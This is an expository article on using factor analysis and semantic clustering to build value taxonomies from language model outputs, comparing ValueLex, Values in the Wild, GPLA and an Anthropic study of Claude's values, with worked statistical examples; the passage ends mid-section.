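# Factor Analysis and Semantic Clustering for Building Value Taxonomies from Language Model Outputs

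## What is a value taxonomy, and why build one from a model's outputs?

A value taxonomy sorts the many words for what matters, such as "fairness", "thrift" or "loyalty", under a small number of headings. Psychologists have built taxonomies of human values for decades, mostly from questionnaires. More recently, researchers have begun building them from the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked more than 30 models to name their values and got back 43,884 words, which they reduced to 197 distinct terms. A comparison of two models on 197 separate scales is hard to read, and many of the scales would measure nearly the same thing.

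Researchers mainly use two techniques to sort value words under headings. Semantic clustering groups words with similar meanings, so "honesty" and "truthfulness" end up in the same group. Factor analysis groups words that rise and fall together across a set of observations, regardless of what they mean. Headings from either technique can look equally sensible, but the evidence behind them differs, and neither technique alone shows that other models or prompts would produce the same headings.

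The practical reason to build a value taxonomy is that ordinary safety tests are narrow. Biedma and colleagues argue that measuring one known risk, such as gender bias or the invention of false facts, misses risks that nobody foresaw, whereas a profile of a model's values might give a broader picture. But a taxonomy can be tidy and statistically sound without predicting how a model behaves, so whether a value profile does predict behaviour has to be tested separately.

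### What counts as a value in a text

The best-known account of human values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he treats values as the criteria people use to judge actions, events and one another, and distinguishes them by the motivation each expresses. Some researchers use the same terms for language models. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define values as broad motivations behind actions and then look for the values of language models.

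A model's outputs are text, which can support only a modest definition of a value: a consideration that the text states or that shapes what it says. Suppose someone asks a model how many painkillers to take for a headache. The reply gives the maximum dose, warns against alcohol and suggests asking a pharmacist. It never uses the word "safety", but a reader can see that it puts safety ahead of brevity. The reader can record "safety" as a value of the reply without deciding whether the model wants anything or has a lasting disposition to answer this way. Another reply from the same model may express the opposite value, and both count as data.

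A value descriptor is the short name the reader writes down, here "safety". The labeller is the reader, who may be a person or another language model. Because the definition is thin, the measurement depends partly on the labeller. One labeller might file the advice about the pharmacist under "safety" and another under "respect for expertise", and the text gives no way to decide which is right.

### From the dictionary to the factor

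The dictionary is one old source of descriptors. The lexical hypothesis holds that a community develops words for whatever matters to it, and that the most important things tend to get a single word. Psychologists first applied this idea to personality in the early twentieth century. If people often need to tell each other that a neighbour is stingy or brave, for example, their language will have adjectives for those traits. Later researchers extended the hypothesis to social attitudes and values.

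Ye and colleagues describe the usual procedure in four steps. Researchers compile value words, mostly from dictionaries and thesauruses. They remove words that are redundant, ambiguous or rare. They ask people to rate the remaining words, either for themselves or for someone they know. Then they run a factor analysis, or the closely related principal component analysis, on the ratings to find a few dimensions behind them. Because the groups come from statistical patterns in the ratings, no theorist has to decide in advance which values belong together.

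The studies of this kind that Ye and colleagues list include one of Estonian, published by Aavik and Allik in 2002. They took 560 value-related words from a standard Estonian dictionary and cut the list to 78. Volunteers rated themselves on these words, and a principal component analysis of the ratings gave six factors: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realization. All six correlated and loaded on a single, more general dimension, which means that people who rated one kind of value highly tended to rate the others highly too. Some people may care more about values of every sort, or some may use the upper end of any rating scale. Factor analysis of the ratings alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the same ambiguity arises when a language model does the rating.

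Pruning removed six out of every seven words on the Estonian list before anyone rated them, and a value that lost all its words at that stage could not appear as a factor. The size of a factor also depends on the list. A list with ten words for kindness and one for courage is likely to yield a kindness factor but very unlikely to yield a courage factor, because a factor requires at least two words whose ratings vary together.

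A study of a single language also can't show whether its factors apply to people in general or only to speakers of that language. In 2016, De Raad and colleagues compared value taxonomies from the Netherlands, Austria and Spain, and proposed the lexical approach as a remedy for faults they saw in theory-based systems. In his reply, *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), Schwartz largely rejected these criticisms and pointed to links between their factors and his own scheme.

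The lexical hypothesis becomes a different claim when it is applied to language models. Biedma and colleagues assume that a model's significant values sit in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as single words, reasoning that a model gets its beliefs and traits from its training text. But the human version of the hypothesis describes a community that coins words as it needs them, whereas a language model coins very few and takes over a vocabulary that people made for human purposes. The hypothesis therefore gives good reason to expect that a model has words for human values, and much weaker reason to expect a word for any consideration peculiar to models. For example, chatbot replies show a recognisable pattern of keeping to the instructions given at the start of the conversation even when the user pushes against them, and English has no everyday noun for it. A study that asks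 models for single words will tend to miss such values. Ye and colleagues partly avoid this problem by drawing their descriptors from free-form text that the model wrote in answer to other questions.

### Schwartz's circle

In a theory-first system, the theorist states which values exist and how they relate, and only then collects data to see whether people's answers fit. Schwartz, for example, derived ten values from general considerations about human nature and the requirements of social life. They are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

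The ten values form a system rather than a list because they are arranged in a circle. Values that a person can pursue together, such as power and achievement, sit next to each other, and values that conflict sit opposite. Two broad conflicts organise the circle, which Schwartz (2022) describes as common to people everywhere. The first is between openness to change and conservation, so someone who prizes novelty will find it hard to prize custom as well. The second is between self-transcendence (the welfare of others) and self-enhancement (one's own success and standing), so someone set on dominating others will have trouble treating them as equals.

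The circle makes a testable prediction. Each value's correlations with the other nine should fall as you move round the circle, reach their lowest on the far side, and then rise again. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, summarised evidence on the theory from 97 samples in 44 countries. The Estonian study offers a more independent check because it began from a dictionary rather than the ten values. Its six categories correlated only moderately with the scales of Schwartz's questionnaire, so the two sets of headings are not interchangeable. However, its results pointed to the same two dimensions at the broadest level, so these held up better under a change of method than the ten values did.

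### Should models borrow a human system?

Applying Schwartz's values to language models unchanged has several advantages. The definitions and questionnaires already exist, and decades of human results are available for comparison. Models learn from human writing, so it would be unsurprising if the values in their text were related to one another somewhat as human values are. A fixed system also keeps researchers from deriving new categories from each data set, a practice that will always produce categories, some of them accidents of the sample.

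The objections fall into two groups with different remedies. Some concern the questionnaire. Biedma and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Dorner and colleagues that language models tend to agree with whatever statement a test presents, which makes their scores hard to compare with human ones. They also cite Gupta and colleagues, who found in the same year that a model's personality scores shifted with the wording of the prompt. Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. Their results are evidence against self-report as a method, but not against Schwartz's ten values, which a labeller could also look for in a model's ordinary replies.

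Other objections concern the categories themselves. Ye and colleagues argue that a theory-first system reflects the theorist's preconceptions, covers only what the theorist thought of and adapts badly to new settings. This criticism applies especially to language models. Schwartz based his categories partly on human needs, but a language model has no body to keep safe and no pleasures to seek. Models readily name accuracy when asked about their values, yet it has no category of its own among Schwartz's ten. Biedma and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with an exchange in which a model disclaims any inherent sacredness and offers accuracy, objectivity and respect instead. The exchange is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train chatbots to describe themselves in particular ways. A model that disclaims sanctity when asked about itself may still treat a funeral rite or holy book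 with marked reverence when a user mentions one.

Coverage is therefore the better argument for building a taxonomy from a model's outputs. A researcher who scores the outputs only against human schemes will miss any considerations that those schemes leave out. This possibility justifies a search, but the resulting factors might be new or might be Schwartz's under other names. Researchers can only find out by comparing the two sets directly.

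### Five replies and four words

A small invented example can illustrate the few statistical ideas behind such a search. Suppose a labeller reads five replies from a chatbot and marks which of four value descriptors each reply expresses, using 1 for present and 0 for absent. The labeller must use only one word for each consideration.

| Reply | honesty | candour | warmth | encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
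| Comments on a first poem | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advice before a job interview | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer to a tax question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Note of condolence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Review of a business plan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The block of ones and zeros is a data matrix. Each column is a value descriptor and each row is a respondent, a term from when every row was a person. Here a respondent is a single reply, but in other studies it is a whole model or a model under one prompt. The choice changes what the results mean, because descriptors that correlate across replies may not correlate across models.

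A correlation expresses how closely two columns move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For columns $x$ and $y$ it is

$$r = \frac{\overline{xy} - \bar{x}\,\bar{y}}{s_x s_y},$$

where a bar marks an average and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a column's values spread. "Warmth" occurs in three replies of five, so its average is 0.6. "Encouragement" occurs in two, for an average of 0.4. Both occur in the same reply twice, so the average of the products is 0.4. The top of the fraction is 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16, the bottom is 0.24, and the correlation is 0.67.

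A factor is an unobserved dimension that, by assumption, produces correlations like this one. Perhaps some replies are more supportive than others, and a supportive reply tends to show both warmth and encouragement. Nobody observes "supportiveness" directly; the analyst infers it from the columns and chooses the name. A loading is the number that says how strongly a descriptor is tied to a factor. Ye and colleagues write the whole model as

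$$\mathbf{X} = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{\Lambda}^{T} + \epsilon.$$

$\mathbf{X}$ is the data matrix, $\mathbf{F}$ holds each respondent's score on each factor, $\mathbf{\Lambda}$ holds the loadings and $\epsilon$ is the part of the data the factors don't explain. A reply's score for "warmth" is its supportiveness multiplied by the loading of "warmth", plus a remainder. If the columns are on a common scale and a single factor accounts for the correlation between two of them, that correlation equals the product of their loadings. Equal loadings of about 0.82 would therefore account for the 0.67 between "warmth" and "encouragement". Five replies are far too few for reliable estimates, but the same arithmetic applies to larger samples.

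Semantic clustering groups words by meaning. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that a language model computes for words or passages so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each word can be treated as a point in space, with "honesty" close to "candour" and farther from "warmth". A cluster is a group of points that are nearer to one another than to the rest. The widely used K-means method finds clusters by placing a chosen number of centres, assigning every word to its nearest centre, moving each centre to the average position of its words, and repeating the last two steps until nothing changes.

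### Alike in meaning, or merely found together

Clustering would put "honesty" and "candour" in one group because they mean nearly the same thing. In the table, their correlation is −0.67. The labeller could use only one word for each consideration, so a reply that got "honesty" never got "candour", and a factor analysis run directly on these columns would place the two words at opposite ends of a dimension. If the labeller had instead rated every reply on every word from 0 to 10, the same replies would probably have scored high on both, and the correlation would have been positive.

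"Warmth" and "encouragement" are the opposite case, because they differ in meaning but correlate in the table. The note of condolence is warm but doesn't encourage anyone to do anything, and a stern coach can encourage without warmth. The two correlate here because two of the five requests came from nervous people who wanted help with something they were about to attempt or had just made. If the requests included more condolences and more stern coaching, the correlation could disappear without any change in what the words mean.

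Biedma and colleagues combine both kinds of grouping. They use factor analysis to find words that appear together across responses, then cluster the words' embeddings to refine the groups by meaning. Factor analysis depends on what the chatbot wrote, but clustering the four words requires only the words and an embedding model, so the five replies don't affect the clusters.

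## What taxonomies have been built from model outputs so far?

In April 2024 Biedma and colleagues published ValueLex, to their knowledge the first value system derived from language models instead of people. Some later projects identified values in hundreds of thousands of real conversations, and others scored models that were told to act out a stated value. Every project produced three to five broad categories, several with similar names. But the projects differ in what they treat as a respondent and in whether they group values by meaning or by co-occurrence, so categories with similar names can reflect quite different findings.

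### Asking models for words

Biedma and colleagues wrote 15 versions of one prompt. A typical version is "Name the values that inform your responses." Eight include a reminder that the model is a language model, which probably steers its answers towards words that describe a good assistant.

The study lists 32 models, including GPT-4, Gemini and several sizes of LLaMA 2. Factor analysis needs many more rows than that, so the study counted the same model at different sampling settings as separate respondents. These settings control how a model picks its next word. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more frequent, while top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to p. For example, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 is one respondent. This gave 525 respondents, about 16 per model. Respondents from the same model share all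 their training, so two of them are more like one person answering twice than two people. The 525 rows therefore provide far less independent evidence than 525 volunteers would.

Biedma and colleagues used fixed rules and GPT-4's judgement to extract 43,884 words from the answers, about 84 per respondent. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on the 197 distinct terms, meaning that they didn't specify beforehand which terms belonged together. They used the eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each candidate dimension accounts for, to choose the number of dimensions. After the clustering step, they had GPT-4 name the results to keep their own biases out, although GPT-4 was also one of the respondents.

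The outcome was three dimensions with two subdimensions each.

| Dimension | Subdimension | Example descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-Competent | accuracy, improvement, completeness, knowledge |
| Competence | User-Oriented | helpful, factual, cooperativeness, informative |
| Character | Social | friendliness, empathetic |
| Character | Idealistic | altruism, patriotism, environmentalism, freedom |
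| Integrity | Professional | confidentiality, explainability, accessibility |
| Integrity | Ethical | unbiased, justice |

The paper has a chart of the correlations between the six subdimensions but no table of loadings, so it is hard to tell which step produced which group. "Patriotism" and "environmentalism" might share a heading because the same respondents named both, or because an embedding model places most political ideals near one another. Similarity in meaning can't be the only basis for the groups, since "accuracy" and "factual" ended up in different subdimensions.

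Biedma and colleagues see a partial overlap with Schwartz's ten values. They find achievement and power inside Competence, and benevolence and universalism inside Character, while Integrity seems to them the most specific to language models. Opposite values conflict in Schwartz's circle, but they report that the three dimensions of ValueLex don't inherently conflict, which they attribute to models having no personal motives. A simpler explanation is that the prompts never made two values compete, since a model listing its values can add "empathy" after "accuracy" without giving anything up.

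Biedma and colleagues found a different structure when they ran the same procedure on models that had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions and behave as their developers intend. The 183 respondents supplied 11,652 words, of which 564 were distinct. That is one distinct word for every 21, compared with one for every 223 in the main study. The words included "religion", "family", "marriage" and "money", and they fell into four groups, which Biedma and colleagues call change, conservation, transcendence and enhancement. These names nearly match those of the four broad regions of Schwartz's circle.

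Biedma and colleagues conclude that models absorb human values from their training text and that later training replaces them with something more specialised. The result fits that account, but a pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions about itself. A pretrained LLaMA 2 model given the opening "I...", for example, continued with a question about upgrading computer memory. When such a model continues "List your values" with "Family, Cherish, Happiness, Work, Money", the words reflect the lists of values that people have put on the web, so it isn't surprising that they look human. The labels add little evidence, because GPT-4's training text almost certainly included accounts of Schwartz's theory.

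It is unclear whether the 525 respondents in Biedma and colleagues' main study included the pretrained models. A figure caption attributes the three-dimension structure to all the models, but the appendix describes the 197 terms as coming from aligned models. If the pretrained models were included, the full vocabulary should contain at least the 564 words they supplied, unless Biedma and colleagues filtered it much more heavily. The comparison between the two structures therefore has an uncertain baseline.

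Biedma and colleagues then used their system to measure models by having each one complete 50 sentence openings, such as "My greatest worry is", adapted from a personality test that Julian Rotter published in 1950. GPT-4 scored how well each completion fitted a value dimension, from 0 (conflict) through 3 (neutral) to 6 (good fit). Its scores agreed with human ones at a weighted kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Pretrained models scored close to neutral on every dimension. Further training raised the scores. Larger models scored higher on Competence and slightly lower on the other dimensions. These results don't show whether the six dimensions are the right ones, because GPT-4 would score completions on any six it was given.

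Ye and colleagues object that the ValueLex word list is subject to the biases of self-report, that the correlations behind its groups are unvalidated, and that nobody had checked the finished system for reliability or usefulness. The first objection is the most basic because every later step depends on the words the models produced.

### Reading values off real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) looked for Claude's values in its conversations instead of asking Claude to report them. The researchers, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many conversations, such as a request for the boiling point of ethanol, leave little room for values, so the researchers used a language model to separate mainly factual replies from those that needed interpretation.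 Human reviewers checked a sample of these decisions and found 94% of them accurate. Filtering left 308,210 subjective conversations, or 44% of the original sample.

Huang and colleagues define an AI value as a normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about a response or settles on one. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a labeller to find places where Claude endorsed something the user cared about, introduced a consideration of its own, or implied one by redirecting the request. Suppose a user complains that a job doesn't match the role they signed up for. The labeller might record "personal agency" if Claude suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if Claude suggests using the time to build new skills.

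The labeller found about four values per conversation and 3,307 distinct values across the sample. Only 1.4% of conversations had none. To protect privacy, the labeller recorded users' values only when people stated them outright, so 54.9% of conversations had no recorded user value. Also for privacy, the analysis tool discarded any feature found in only one or a few conversations, so very rare values could not enter the taxonomy.

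The remaining values were very unevenly distributed. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the subjective conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, followed by "transparency", "clarity" and "thoroughness", all above 14%. The sixth most common, "efficiency", appeared in only 6.6%. Three quarters of the 3,307 values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. A column for one of these rare values would be almost all zeros, and its correlations with other columns would be close to meaningless.

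To build their hierarchy, Huang and colleagues turned each value into an embedding and applied k-means clustering. This gave 266 clusters at the lowest level, 26 at the next and five at the top. They generated names and descriptions for the clusters, then edited them by hand. The top five are Practical, Epistemic (concerning knowledge and reasoning), Social, Protective and Personal values. Practical and Epistemic values together account for more than half of all the values the labeller recorded. The Personal cluster is broad and includes artistic expression, spiritual fulfilment and pleasure.

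Human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the labeller rarely invented values, but weaker evidence about its choice of words, because a reviewer can accept "professional growth" where another labeller would have written "ambition" or "resilience". The figure does not measure the quality of the five headings, which depend on the embeddings and the clustering.

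Those headings rest on meaning alone. Two values can sit side by side in the hierarchy without ever turning up in the same conversation. Huang and colleagues had the data to study co-occurrence among values, but used it to answer another question, namely which values go with which tasks. For each pairing of a value $i$ and a task $j$ they calculated an adjusted residual,

$$r_{ij} = \frac{O_{ij} - E_{ij}}{\sqrt{E_{ij}\,(1-p_{i\cdot})(1-p_{\cdot j})}},$$

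where $O_{ij}$ is the number of times the pairing occurred, $E_{ij}$ is the number to expect if value and task were unrelated, and $p_{i\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot j}$ are the shares of the value and of the task in the whole table. An invented case shows the scale. Take a table of 100,000 entries in which a value makes up 1% and a task 2%. Chance alone would produce about 20 pairings. If there were 80, the residual would be 60 divided by 4.4, or about 13.6, whereas an unrelated pair would seldom go beyond 2 or 3.

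"Historical accuracy" was unusually common in analysis of controversial historical events (a residual of 24.55), as was "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. Claude's values also varied with the user's. It tended to respond to "authenticity" with "authenticity", and to "deception" with "ethical integrity" and "honesty". It strongly resisted the user in only 3.0% of conversations. These associations make a factor analysis of such data harder to interpret, because two values may occur together only because the same topic or kind of user calls for both.

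Huang and colleagues also found an apparent equivalent among Claude's values for every one of Schwartz's values and for all 36 listed by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. But they found few human frameworks that could accommodate values such as "logical coherence". The human lists therefore seem incomplete for a chatbot rather than wrong. However, Claude labelled the values in its own responses, and Anthropic trains it to be helpful, honest and harmless. That training may lead Claude to use the same vocabulary whatever it reads.

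### Scoring models that play a part

Ye and colleagues combined free text with something closer to a psychological survey. Their Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach (GPLA) starts with existing collections of text by language models, including the answers gathered for ValueLex. One model breaks the text into "perceptions", short statements with a value behind them, and a second model names the values. When two names overlap heavily in wording or meaning, the procedure keeps the more frequent one, assuming that an agent uses a word more often if the value matters more to it.

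Ye and colleagues paired each of 33 models with 21 value-anchoring prompts, which instruct a model to answer as someone who holds a stated value. Each pairing counted as one respondent, for a total of 693. They chose models trained to follow instructions because those are the ones the public uses. Rather than rate themselves, the respondents answered other questions, and another model used their answers to score where each respondent stood on every value in the list.

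A principal component analysis of the scores gave five factors: Social Responsibility, Risk-Taking, Rule-Following, Self-Competence and Rationality. The five values that load most strongly on each of the first four factors follow in descending order.

| Factor | Values with the highest loadings | Range of the loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork, equality, unity | 0.890 to 0.825 |
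| Risk-Taking | challenge, boldness, adventure, change, thrill-seeking | 0.812 to 0.728 |
| Rule-Following | realism, order, responsibility, prudence, efficiency | 0.708 to 0.669 |
| Self-Competence | confidence, impact, proactivity, achievement, recognition | 0.601 to 0.455 |

If the factors are uncorrelated, the square of a loading is the share of a value's variance that the factor accounts for. Social Responsibility would then account for 79% of the variance in "equity", but Self-Competence for only 21% of the variance in "achievement", a difference that a list of factor names doesn't show. Respondents who scored high on equity nearly always scored high on empathy too, but a respondent's Self-Competence would predict its achievement score only roughly.

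The table also shows that "responsibility" has one of the highest loadings on Rule-Following, beside "order" and "prudence", even though another factor is called Social Responsibility. A person sorting the words by meaning might well have put it under Social Responsibility. Its loading on Rule-Following is the kind of information that a correlational method can supply but a clustering of words cannot.

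The value-anchoring prompts create larger differences between a model's rows than varying only the sampling settings, as in ValueLex, but they also make the correlations harder to interpret. The 21 rows from each model differ only in the instruction. If an instruction tells a model to prize adventure, its replies will probably also express boldness and a liking for challenge, so those columns will correlate across the data. The Risk-Taking factor would then appear even if no model took risks without being told to, because it would describe how models portray an adventurous person. Without such instructions, the same models might show a different structure, or too little variation to show one.

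GPLA treats Risk-Taking and Rule-Following as two separate factors, whereas Schwartz's circle places openness to change and conservation at opposite ends. Ye and colleagues also compared their five factors with Schwartz's values on statistical fit, predicting how safe a model is, and training a model towards a chosen set of values. They report that their factors did better on all three.

### Finding the values that share a conversation

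Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) again uses real conversations, this time to see which values occur together. The researchers merged the 3,307 values from the earlier study by hand into 339. They sampled 309,815 subjective conversations evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai, or roughly 5,000 for each pairing of model and language. Claude marked all 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling and the conversations came from a two-week period in May 2026.

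The resulting data matrix has the same form as the invented one with five replies and four words, but it has about 105 million cells. The mix of requests can create correlations here too, as the nervous users did in that example, so the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. This means they removed the part of each column that these variables predict and looked for patterns in what was left. Controlling for users' values is sensible because Claude often mirrors them. These controls are imperfect, since two requests for career advice can have the same recorded task and topic even when one writer is anxious and the other is not.

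The researchers then applied what they call dimensionality reduction, a family of techniques that includes factor analysis and principal component analysis. This produced four axes, each running between two groups of values.

| Axis | Strongest values at the first end | Strongest values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences, engagement | responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
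| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, warmth, positivity, encouragement | rigor, accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, depth and substance, user empowerment, critical thinking | brevity, respect for preferences, compliance, accommodation |
| Candor vs. Execution | intellectual honesty, honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | results orientation, optimization, action orientation, order |

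Some values help define two axes. "Transparency" contributes to both Rigor and Candor, and "accommodation" to both Deference and Brevity. On each axis, about 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than the average, so it summarizes a few dozen values at most, and the rest sit close to the middle.

The four axes capture 15% of the variation that remained after the controls, according to The Decoder. If the 339 values varied equally and independently, any four dimensions would capture little more than 1%, so the axes clearly reflect real regularities. Some of the other 85% will be error in the labels, and some will be considerations specific to a single conversation. Still, two conversations with the same position on all four axes can differ a great deal in the values Claude expressed.

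According to Anthropic, the more Claude expresses the values at one end of an axis, the less it tends to express those at the other. The Decoder reports that this holds for Deference and Caution and for Warmth and Rigor, but that the ends of the other two axes could occur together. The ends of an axis needn't be true opposites. Suppose that longer replies contain both more candour and more practical steps. The sum of the two then mostly measures the length of the reply, but an analyst can still use the difference between them as an axis. A score towards Execution then means that the reply has more practical steps relative to candour, though it may still be quite candid.

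Anthropic averaged the positions of each model's conversations. Opus 4.7 lies 0.24 standard deviations towards Caution and 0.23 towards Depth, measured from the mean of all conversations. It flags risks unprompted and pushes back on false assumptions. Sonnet 4.6 lies 0.14 towards Deference, 0.17 towards Warmth and 0.14 towards Brevity, and it uses more humour and more often affirms what the user has written. Opus 4.6 stays within about 0.10 of the mean on Rigor, Deference and Brevity. The largest gap between two models is 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on Deference vs. Caution. If positions on that axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Gaps of this size are easy to detect when averaging so many conversations, but a user could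 hardly identify the model from one reply.

Anthropic points out that the profiles match how users and its own staff describe the models, and takes this as a sign that the method tracks something real. The Decoder replies that the profiles mostly agree with descriptions Anthropic itself had published, so the agreement isn't an independent check. Another difficulty is that Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own conversations and those of two closely related models. The researchers reviewed labels by hand, and they needed to test 800 conversations in translation because the axes also show differences between languages.

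A study of Claude can't show whether other companies' models would produce the same axes. Work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives some reason to doubt that they would. Researchers gave models from several companies scenarios that required trading one value off against another, then counted the values expressed in answers to the scenarios that divided the models most. Claude models favoured "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity and objectivity" more consistently than the others did, but only some values showed a clear pattern by company. However, the counts measure how often models express each value, which could differ between companies even if the same values occur together in all their models.

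### Do the headings match?

Someone who knew only the names could line up the four sets of dimensions like this.

| Apparent theme | Biedma and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing a task well | Competence | Practical | Self-Competence | Execution |
| Knowledge and reasoning | (within Competence) | Epistemic | Rationality | Rigor |
| Regard for other people | Character | Social | Social Responsibility | Warmth |
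| Avoiding harm and wrongdoing | Integrity | Protective | Rule-Following | Caution |
| No clear partner | – | Personal | Risk-Taking | Deference, Depth, Brevity, Candor |

In the first four rows, the headings match more closely than the words under them. The closest match of names in the table is between ValueLex's subdimension Self-Competent and GPLA's factor Self-Competence. ValueLex's examples are accuracy, improvement, completeness and knowledge. GPLA lists confidence, impact, proactivity, achievement and recognition. The lists share no words, and ValueLex's is about getting answers right, while GPLA's is about ambition.

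The categories in the row on regard for others match more closely, because "empathy" appears under both Character in ValueLex and Social Responsibility in GPLA. But "equity" has the highest loading on Social Responsibility, and "equality" loads nearly as high, while ValueLex puts "fairness" under Integrity. GPLA therefore groups kindness with fairness, whereas ValueLex separates them. The placement of "efficiency" varies even more. It falls under Competence in ValueLex, Rule-Following in GPLA and the Rigor end of an axis in Anthropic's study, and is grouped with different values each time.

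The last column doesn't fit the table. Warmth and Rigor are opposite ends of one axis, so a conversation that moves towards one moves away from the other. In GPLA, Social Responsibility and Rationality are separate factors, and a respondent can score high on both. Matching one end of an axis with a whole factor loses the contrast that defines the axis.

Some of the agreement among the four studies was likely from the start because their word lists are not fully independent. Ye and colleagues drew part of their vocabulary from the ValueLex answers, and Anthropic's 339 values are a condensed version of the list that Huang and colleagues made. The naming also makes the taxonomies look more alike. GPT-4 chose the names in ValueLex, and both people and models often choose names like "competence" or "care" for groups of approving words.

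The mismatches are just as hard to interpret. Risk-Taking has no counterpart in the other three studies, perhaps because users seldom give a chatbot reason to express a love of thrills, whereas a value-anchoring prompt can elicit it directly. Depth vs. Brevity has no counterpart either. A model asked to list its values is unlikely to mention brevity, but a labeller can easily see whether a reply is brief. Brevity counts as a value under the modest definition these studies use because it shapes what a reply contains, though one could call it a matter of style. The missing counterparts may reflect the situations each study sampled more than the models.

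The studies also differ in what each row of data represents. ValueLex correlated words across models and sampling settings, GPLA across models in various roles, and Anthropic across single conversations. Huang and colleagues built their hierarchy without correlating values. Values that correlate across conversations need not correlate across models, so even identical headings would support different claims. To find out whether two of these studies share a factor, a researcher would have to score the same descriptors in both datasets and compare the loadings.

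## How do the ways of eliciting and scoring values shape the correlations?

A factor analysis uses only the correlations between descriptors, not the texts behind them. Two data sets with the same table of correlations give the same factors, even if one comes from models describing themselves and the other from models advising users. Anything that changes the correlations therefore affects the factors, whether it is a model's values, the wording of a question or how the scores are calculated. The loadings don't show which of these was responsible.

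### Three kinds of entry

Researchers have filled their data matrices in three ways. For ValueLex, Biedma and colleagues asked models to list their values, so each entry records whether a word appeared in the answer. Huang and colleagues had a labeller mark which values a piece of free text expresses. For GPLA, Ye and colleagues scored how far a respondent's text supports or opposes a value on a graded scale.

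The way values are elicited and scored can change the sign of a correlation. Suppose a user with a steady job asks whether to start a business, and the model replies that a regular salary is worth a lot but that it would take the risk. A labeller marking which values are present might record both "security" and "boldness", since the reply gives weight to each. A graded score would be positive for boldness and negative for security. Over many such replies, the two values would correlate positively in the presence data and negatively in the graded data. If someone asks the same model to list its values, it may answer "helpfulness, honesty, accuracy", which includes neither value, so such lists wouldn't show how the two are correlated.

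Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, developed the graded score that GPLA uses. A language model that they trained for the purpose judges each short statement in a text against each value. If the statement is relevant to the value and takes a side, its score is

$$w = p(\text{support}) - p(\text{oppose}).$$

A statement with a 15% probability of supporting security and a 75% probability of opposing it scores −0.6. An irrelevant or neutral statement gets no score, rather than a zero. The respondent's score for a value is the average over the scored statements. On 200 test statements about values absent from its training, this model got the direction right 91.5% of the time.

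Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, use a coarser scale on which a text resonates with a value, contradicts it or is neutral. They had GPT-4 write comments for and against college entrance tests in response to a news story about colleges dropping them. Both sets of comments supported fair admissions, but they took opposite positions on how good the tests are. A labeller who recorded only whether a comment discusses test quality would have given both sides the same label.

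But stance is harder to label than presence. The classifier that Friedman and colleagues trained reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.97 on statements about values, but only 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets. Mislabelled stances weaken correlations. If a labeller scores single replies as +1 or −1, both scores are equally common, and one sign in ten is flipped at random, the correlation between two values shrinks to 64% of its true size.

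The correlations depend on the questions as well as the scoring. Ye and colleagues had a language model write one question for each of their 123 values, and told it to prefer dilemmas because direct questions draw bland or flattering answers. Their example is a chance to help others that requires some personal sacrifice. An answer that favours one side of a dilemma counts against the other, so dilemmas produce negative correlations more easily than lists do. Every GPLA respondent answered the same 123 questions, so differences in topic can't create correlations, as they can in a sample of real conversations.

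### Correlations that arithmetic creates

Suppose every response lists exactly 5 words out of 20, and that all 20 are equally likely and have nothing to do with one another. Each word appears in a quarter of the lists. Any two words appear together in

$$\frac{5 \times 4}{20 \times 19} = 0.0526$$

of them, slightly less than the 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 that independence would give, because a word that takes one of the five places leaves only four for the others. Dividing the difference by the variance of a column, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, gives a correlation of −0.053, or −1/19. The length of the list cancels out, so $n$ equally likely words correlate at −1/(n − 1) whatever the fixed length.

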